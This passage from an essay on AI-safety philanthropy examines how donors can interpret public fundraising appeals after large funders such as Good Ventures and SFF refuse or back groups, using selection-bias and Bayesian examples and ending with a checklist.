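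Dickens had noted Open Philanthropy's grants to several other groups, such as $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, and he has friends at Palisade. Either the record of Palisade's grant was not yet public or he overlooked it. The day before Lawsen's reply, a commenter had urged him to ask the organisations to check his notes before he published. Palisade could then have told him about the grant. Jason, another commenter, thought that having to contact about 28 groups would put people off writing such lists.

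The grant also weakens the premise behind Dickens's rule. He listed Palisade, CAIP and PauseAI US as the only groups that tried to persuade policymakers, prioritized extinction risk, worked on American policy and needed money. Open Philanthropy had funded Palisade, so it was not avoiding such groups altogether. The grant may have been more for Palisade's research than its persuasion, since the grant record mentions only the study of AI capabilities, and Dickens wrote that Palisade was about to shift from building demonstrations to using them with policymakers.

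In May 2025, the month of CAIP's appeal, Palisade received a second grant, of $1,843,463, according to Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. Dickens had been nearly indifferent between the two groups, and put CAIP slightly ahead partly because he expected institutions to find its message harder to accept. He was right that CAIP would struggle more. But both groups warned Washington about extinction, so a general dislike of people who do so can't explain why Open Philanthropy backed one and refused the other. The reason could be that CAIP was a 501(c)(4) while Palisade is an ordinary charity, or that Open Philanthropy doubted CAIP's political skill.

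By contrast, Dickens's first choice, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, received a Speculation Grant from SFF but nothing from SFF's main process. Mikhail Samin, the critic of Lightcone, who runs the fund, reported this in the thread. He said it should lower readers' opinion of his work and raise their estimate of what an extra donation would do.

A month later Samin passed on SFF's feedback. Two recommenders had assessed the project positively, and he understood that the panel had wanted to give it less than the Speculation Grant had already provided. One critical commenter warned that the project might flood effective altruism with people who did not share the movement's background ideas. The commenter thought the project might deserve some support, but put other groups first. So "nothing in the main round" may mean that a panel liked a project but thought it already had enough money. PauseAI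 US, which also received Speculation Grants and no more money that year, may have been in the same position.

Palisade was not actively raising money when Dickens wrote about it, but it began a public appeal on 18 December 2025, after its second and larger grant from Good Ventures. Palisade Research (2025) reported having about seven months of money left. It wanted to keep operating through 2026, hire two to four research engineers, and add two or three people to explain its findings to the public. It did not name any funder that had refused it. By then, SFF had promised to match donations dollar for dollar, up to $1,133,000.

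The public response seems to have been modest. One of Palisade Research's donation pages, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, shows $52,667 raised, less than 5% of what Palisade needed to collect the full match. Palisade also took gifts directly, so the total is probably higher.

### When a funder's support leads to an appeal

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers matching pledges to encourage groups to raise money. According to its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF wants to spread the funding of its causes across more donors, make groups better at fundraising, and let other donors influence how much a group gets. A match is therefore a sign of support, but a weaker one than a grant of the same size, because SFF is leaving part of the decision to others.

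Smaller groups make the same kind of appeal. AI Safety Camp, which helps people do research and find jobs in the field, asked for donations that SFF would match until 31 March 2026. Up to $50,000 of the match was still available. Donors had to email a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them, so that SFF could confirm their gifts qualified for the match.

Modeling Cooperation builds software that helps researchers study competition between AI developers. SFF offered it up to $26,000, but only if it raised at least $10,000 from other donors. The full match would pay for its team for seven months. If Modeling Cooperation had raised only $9,000, it would have received nothing from SFF, and it could have truthfully told later donors that it had no SFF grant even though SFF had been willing to fund it.

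Modeling Cooperation had to appeal to the public to get the large funder's money. Readers can usually recognise such cases because groups advertise a match prominently. But counting these appeals would inflate an estimate of how much good work large funders have turned down.

### The cases compared

| Group | Large funder's backing | Did the appeal name a refusal? | Amount sought | Reason given |
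|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025; $289,000 from SFF | no | $40,800 per extra fellow, no total | growth |
| Forethought | endorsement by Coefficient Giving and Longview | no | $3.9 million, or $2.4 million for the basic budget | growth and six more months of funding |
| Palisade Research | $3.5 million from Good Ventures in two grants; SFF match | no | $1.133 million to collect the full match | operating through 2026, and new staff |
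| AI Safety Camp | SFF match | not in its opening pitch | $50,000 to collect the rest of the match | using the match before it expired |
| Modeling Cooperation | SFF match | not in its summary | $26,000 to collect the full match, $10,000 at least | seven months of work |

None of the five groups gave independence from its funders as a main reason for its appeal, although that reason would most help donors who distrust Coefficient Giving. SFF wants the groups it supports to have that independence, but the groups mostly talked about what they would do with the money.

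The "no" entries need some caution, because funded groups may leave out refusals that unfunded groups would report. A group that gets 96% of its cash gifts from one source has a strong reason not to complain about it in public, even if that source has just turned down half of the group's plans. CAIP and PauseAI US had less to lose when they named Open Philanthropy. The table shows that backing and appealing often go together, but not how often backed groups have also been refused.

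These five groups are also not a random sample, since this section includes only groups that large funders supported. How strongly an appeal should suggest that a large funder refused the group depends on what share of all groups that appeal have such support.

A large funder's support can also arrive after an appeal. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, including SFF's match. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI then reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. A donor who had inferred from Moskovitz's 2024 comments about the rationality community that he would not fund MIRI would have been wrong within two years.

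## How biased the sample of appeals is, and how to check one

Some appeals, such as those from MATS and Forethought, do not follow a refusal. Those that do are a skewed sample of what large funders turn down. A donor hears why a funder refused a project only if the project survives long enough to appeal, has an audience that might give, and chooses to state a reason. Some kinds of project are less likely than others to meet each of these conditions.

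### Which projects survive and find an audience

Many refused projects end before anyone writes an appeal. Lundin points out that someone who wants to start an organisation has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. Applicants who cannot raise money in time may choose the job or a PhD, and slow decisions make this more likely. SFF takes five months from its deadline to its decisions and runs one main round a year, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of SFF's 2026 recommenders. The recommender also thinks the long application form stops some promising projects from applying, so they never receive a refusal.

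Some projects that large funders decline close, and others quickly find a different funder and have no need to appeal. The groups that appeal therefore tend to be those that did neither, and established groups can hold out longest. MIRI had about $10 million in reserve when it launched its 2025 appeal, and Lightcone had a creditor willing to let it postpone an interest payment. Someone with an idea for a three-month pilot usually has no reserves and no such creditor.

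*Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* gave donors examples of these missing projects. The LTFF's managers invented each example based on one to three recent applications, to represent the most promising work they had turned down for lack of money. They wrote the list to raise money for the LTFF, and it does not cover what happened to the applicants.

For a public appeal to work, a surviving group also needs readers who might give. Lundin argues that individual donors mostly notice organisations with communications staff and established networks, and so tend to fund the groups that least need another dollar. Lundin was urging donors to give through a fund instead, but the cases fit the argument fairly well. Lightcone, for example, runs the forum where it posts its appeals. A group that briefs conservative politicians has few supporters on the EA Forum, and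 asking for money there might harm its standing with those politicians.

As an invented example, suppose large funders refuse 60 rationality community projects and 60 conservative policy projects. If 40% of the rationality projects and 5% of the conservative ones then appeal to the public, donors will see 24 rationality appeals and 3 conservative ones. They might conclude that funders turn down eight rationality projects for every conservative one, although the funders refused equal numbers.

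Differences in survival can make the distortion worse. If 90% of the community projects but only half of the policy projects last long enough to appeal, and the survivors appeal at the same rates as before, donors will see about 22 community appeals and one or two policy appeals, a false ratio of about 14 to 1.

A donor who knew the true rates could correct for them, since 24 divided by 40% and 3 divided by 5% both give 60, but nobody knows these rates for real projects. Lists by people who saw the applications avoid the problem of audience, so Todd's list of neglected categories and SFF's list of further funding opportunities are better guides than a count of forum posts, though they cover only groups that applied to SFF.

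### What a stated reason is worth

Applicants choose which reason for a refusal to give in an appeal, and they often do not know the real one. Linch Zhang, an LTFF manager, published disguised examples of refusals in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). In one, a scientist told Zhang that an applicant's supposedly new line of research was already common in the field. In others, the fund had paid for earlier work and found the results mediocre, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason on the list. A few applicants had faked data, plagiarised or broken contracts, which they would be unlikely to mention in an appeal.

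Applicants also learn what evaluators like to hear. After serving as an SFF recommender in 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the process rewarded groups for requesting a lot of money and telling a clear story that linked them to credible people. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he reported that he had served again and seen many applications that did this. Groups can adapt their appeals to donors in the same way, for example by saying that a funder was worried about its reputation, which is an attractive explanation to donors who already distrust large funders.

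Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight such a claim deserves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that funders refuse 1,000 applicants, 100 of them for reasons other than merit. Of those 100, 80% say so in public. Of the 900 refused on merit, 30% make the same claim, because they are mistaken or because it sounds better.

1. The 100 applicants refused for other reasons produce 80 true claims.
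2. The 900 applicants refused on merit produce 270 false claims.
3. Donors therefore see 350 claims, of which 80 are true, or about 23%.
4. Suppose the funder's staff publicly support 50% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. That gives 40 supported claims that are true and about 5 that are false.
5. A claim that staff support is therefore true about 88% of the time.

The applicant's claim raises the probability from 10% to 23%, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true. Staff support is much stronger evidence, because true claims are 25 times as likely as false ones to receive it, whereas applicants refused for other reasons are only about 2.7 times as likely to make the claim as those refused on merit.

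The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Claim alone | Claim with staff support |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23% | 88% |
| 5% of refusals are for other reasons | 12% | 78% |
| 25% of refusals are for other reasons | 47% | 96% |
| 80% of refusals are for other reasons | 91% | over 99% |
| 60% of applicants refused on merit make the claim | 13% | 79% |
| staff support 10% of false claims | 23% | 60% |
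| staff support only 10% of true claims | 23% | 60% |

The share of refusals made for reasons other than cost-effectiveness makes the biggest difference, and donors sometimes have information about it. Zhang wrote that the LTFF and other funders mainly turn projects down because the expected results do not justify the cost, which suggests a low share for most applicants. But a figure such as 80% is reasonable for a rationality community project that asked Good Ventures for money in late 2024, because Moskovitz had already said that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community. The applicant's word adds little to that announcement.

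Silence from staff is probably only weak evidence against a claim. If staff usually support half of the true claims, their silence lowers the probability that a claim is true from 23% to 13%. If they support only a tenth, the probability falls to 21%. Staff rarely comment on particular refusals, so the smaller drop is probably closer to reality.

### Published acceptance rates

The LTFF published the best figures. According to its payout report, written mainly by Zhang, its managers considered 825 applications between May 2023 and March 2024 and approved 159 (19%). Excluding applications they rejected at first glance, the approval rate was 24%.

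| Funder | Applications | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825, or 672 without quick rejections | 159 | 19%, or 24% |
| SFF, 2025 | about 120 that reached the recommenders | 89 organisations | roughly 74% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |

In 11 months, the managers of one small fund rejected 513 applications that they had taken seriously enough to evaluate. Presumably few of those applicants wrote a public appeal.

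The LTFF's standard for approval also changed with the amount of money available. The managers raised it at the end of 2022 and several more times in 2023, and it peaked around September. By spring 2024 they had more money and had returned to roughly the standard of early 2023, and they expected projects just below the peak standard to pass. An application rejected on merit in September 2023 could therefore have been approved six months later.

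The LTFF often approved a grant when only one manager was enthusiastic about it. For example, a group that builds websites for the AI safety field got $99,330 because one manager strongly supported it, although two others who had studied the application were not convinced. A refusal therefore usually meant that no manager was very excited about the project.

SFF does not seem to publish an acceptance rate, but about three quarters of the proposals that reached its panel in 2025 seem to have received something. An SFF staff member, replying to *SFF is very suboptimal*, said there were about 120 proposals that year, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted 89 organisations with recommendations. The estimate is rough because some organisations may have submitted more than one proposal. Nearly all of these proposals had already passed the Speculation Grant screen, and outsiders do not know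 how many others failed it.

An SFF refusal may also mean that nobody had time to look closely. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications in 2024, read most of them once, and apologised to groups with great projects that he might have supported if he had investigated more. He was most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, which he admitted favoured insiders. The 2026 recommender reported that SFF had asked panel members to spend an hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. SFF's staff said panel members had to form an opinion on only 50.

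The small grants programme that Scott Alexander runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, received 654 applications in 2025. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he told the unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas he could not fund for "contingent reasons". Sometimes he could not evaluate an idea in enough depth, had a complicated conflict of interest, or did not have enough money.

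These examples suggest that the 10% in the calculation is too low if it includes refusals for lack of time. It may still be about right for refusals over politics or reputation, the kind that appeals usually describe.

### The winner's curse

When CAIP appealed, a commenter warned that a group every well-informed funder had passed over was probably worse than it looked. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions. In 1971 the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on drilling rights they had won at auction. Each company estimated how much oil was under a tract. The company with the highest estimate usually won, and that estimate was usually too high.

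Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that a donor's gift makes little difference if other people would have funded the project anyway. It matters most when everyone else has declined, but they may have declined because they knew something the donor does not.

Suppose a project does 80 cents of good per dollar, and each donor funds only projects they think do at least a dollar's worth. The donors' estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. Each donor has about a 16% chance of overrating the project enough to fund it. If ten donors judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 82%.

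Funders' estimates of a group's value vary a lot. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track recommended $12,000 for the research group PIBBSS, while its Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000. These amounts exaggerate the disagreement, because each recommender's money goes first to that recommender's favourites. But a group that needs only one enthusiastic donor can find one even if most people who look at it are unimpressed.

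This argument assumes that the other funders refused on merit. Suppose half of all projects do $1.20 of good per dollar and the other half do 80 cents, with the same variation in estimates. A funder judging on merit would refuse 16% of the better projects and 84% of the worse ones, so a project it refuses is about five times as likely to be a worse one as a better one. A funder that avoids all community projects to protect its reputation would refuse both kinds every time, so its refusal gives a donor no reason to think less of the project.

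Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) supports this reply. It was published on 2 October 2025, the day after Berger announced that Good Ventures was reopening some areas. It says that staff sometimes find "outstanding opportunities" that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative AI policy groups, and that they can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract those donors, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound good, but its staff had also evaluated both sets of grants, which few other people could do.

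When an applicant blames a funder's politics for a refusal, the refusal is still a warning about the project unless that account is true. With the invented numbers above, the account is 23% likely to be true on the applicant's word alone and 88% likely with staff support. Donors should therefore not ignore a refusal just because the applicant says it had nothing to do with merit.

They can also be too cautious. Zhang once tried to investigate some mild concerns about an applicant and learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was fairly sure that none of the concerns had come true. In the comments, someone from Manifund argued that how much donors should worry depends on how much harm a bad project can do. The commenter gave two examples with 100 projects each:

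- One project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of good overall.
- Two projects do 1,000 units of good, three do 1,000 units of harm, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding all of them does 1,000 units of harm overall.

A poor research stipend mostly wastes money, so the first example represents small research grants fairly well. Lobbying is closer to the second example, because a bad law or a partisan fight over AI could do lasting damage. CAIP's donors should therefore worry more about the winner's curse than people who support an independent mathematician.

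An appeal with a short deadline leaves donors little time to ask other funders what they know, even if the deadline is real. CAIP gave donors 30 days, and Lightcone had less than a month's money left in December 2025. Stein-Perlman advises grantmakers not to encourage people to hold back opportunities until they are urgent.

### Funders' own biases

Funders' accounts are not neutral either, and they usually leave out refusals. Zhang gave several reasons for this at the LTFF. Explanations take time, assessments may contain private information, and publishing them can look like an attack on someone weaker. Other funders might also copy a highly subjective judgement. These are good reasons, but they mean that the public mostly hears the applicants' side and cannot tell a project that the LTFF refused over faked data from one that it refused by mistake.

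Coefficient Giving has given similar reasons. *How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* reports that two blog posts on a single subject took their author more than 70 hours. In *Challenges of transparency*, the funder wrote that it did not want the groups it supports to face "significant risks" from working with it. Such tact also makes polite praise hard to interpret. When Longview told CAIP that its work was good but that there were more promising opportunities, Longview may have meant exactly that or may have been softening a harsher judgement.

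Staff also have to consider what their main donor will accept. On the podcast that TimothyTelleenLawton introduced, Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff needed a good project's risk to Good Ventures' reputation to be obviously low, not just low. He had lost funding himself, but his claim fits Berger's earlier warning that Open Philanthropy's staff would set a higher bar for grants likely to use up Good Ventures' attention. If staff drop such projects early, the main donor never has to refuse them, and applicants may hear only that the project fell below the bar. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's lead manager described similarly narrowing his own choices to suit the fund's host charity.

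Some evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving can be frank about its mistakes. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and that this was "too slow". The main reasons he gave were that it had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier spending on technical safety. He thought it had not adjusted fast enough as better AI models made the research more useful. He also thought it had been slow to hire for information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, for which no one on the staff was clearly responsible.

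Berger gained little by admitting this, so his admission is fairly strong evidence. His explanation did not involve politics or reputation. Some technical groups that Open Philanthropy refused before 2025, or never got around to considering, may therefore have deserved money even though nobody had a hidden motive. Appeals that blame politics attract more attention, but a sound project can also miss out because a funder is short of staff or relies on an old opinion. The admission is about the total, so it does not show that any particular refusal was wrong.

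Coefficient Giving repeated the point in October 2025 and asked other donors to correct its "blind spots". It said it was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting technical work before Coefficient Giving increased its own spending.

Its staff also publish suggestions for individual donors every year. In *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Coefficient Giving Staff – 2025* (2025), the technical AI safety team recommended METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and noted that it was not a Coefficient Giving grantee. Staff are therefore willing to send donors to a group that their employer does not fund. But METR is a safe choice, since Mowshowitz had written a year earlier that everyone knew it did great work, including people outside the usual AI safety funders. It was also the only AI suggestion on the list. Recommending an AI lobbying group,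 protest group or digital minds project would have been much better evidence of how freely the staff could speak.

### How to check an appeal

These checks start with records that anyone can search in a few minutes and end with evidence that can take years to appear.

1. **Search the grant records.** Look for the group in Good Ventures' and SFF's lists, and for any charity that receives money on its behalf. A recent grant can disprove a claim that no large funder will help, as Palisade's grant would have corrected Dickens's notes. A missing grant proves much less. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that it withholds some grants for safety, privacy or political reasons, publishes others late, and since 2023 has usually left out the names of individual recipients. Its database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about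 15% of the total in 2024.

2. **Look for an exit grant and note its date.** An exit grant shows that the group had the funder's support and that the funder decided to end some or all of it. This rules out a missed deadline or a group that never applied. Compare the date with the event that the appeal blames. Open Philanthropy made its exit grant for part of Lightcone's work in 2023, so Good Ventures' announcement of June 2024 cannot explain that decision.

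3. **Read what the funder's staff have said, and ask them.** Check the comments under the appeal first. A comment that includes doubts, as Eli Rose's about Lightcone did, is worth more than general praise. Then write to the funder, since Zhang found that other funders often did not even ask whether the LTFF had already refused a project. Stein-Perlman also recommends simply asking other grantmakers, though they may not be able to share everything. A useful question is whether the staff would have considered the group if their main donor had allowed it.

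4. **Find a second account.** Ask the group for the refusal email, and look for former employees or evaluators who have written about the case. Williams's post-mortem of CAIP contained hiring mistakes that the appeal had left out. The author of *SFF is very suboptimal* gives partial support to the claim that SFF had blocked all money for advocacy in 2026. The recommender described confusing new rules meant to limit advocacy grants, which is less than a complete ban. SFF's staff member corrected other parts of the post but not this one. Check that the accounts are independent, too. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy once had staff in common, so early refusals from both may have been largely one opinion.

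5. **See who funded the group later.** Todd wrote in December 2024 that Good Ventures had stopped funding the Foundation for American Innovation. In 2025 SFF recommended $777,000 for it, with more than $350,000 from each of two separate tracks, so several experienced evaluators had a good opinion of its work. Individual donors sometimes get there first. In a 2021 reply in *What are some success stories of grantmakers beating the wider EA community?*, Jonas Vollmer named the Global Challenges Project as one group that donors had backed a few months before large funders did. Later money is weaker evidence if the funder's budget has grown in the meantime, because a project may then pass a lower bar without having improved. This check is no use for groups that have closed, and a donor facing a 30-day deadline cannot wait for it.
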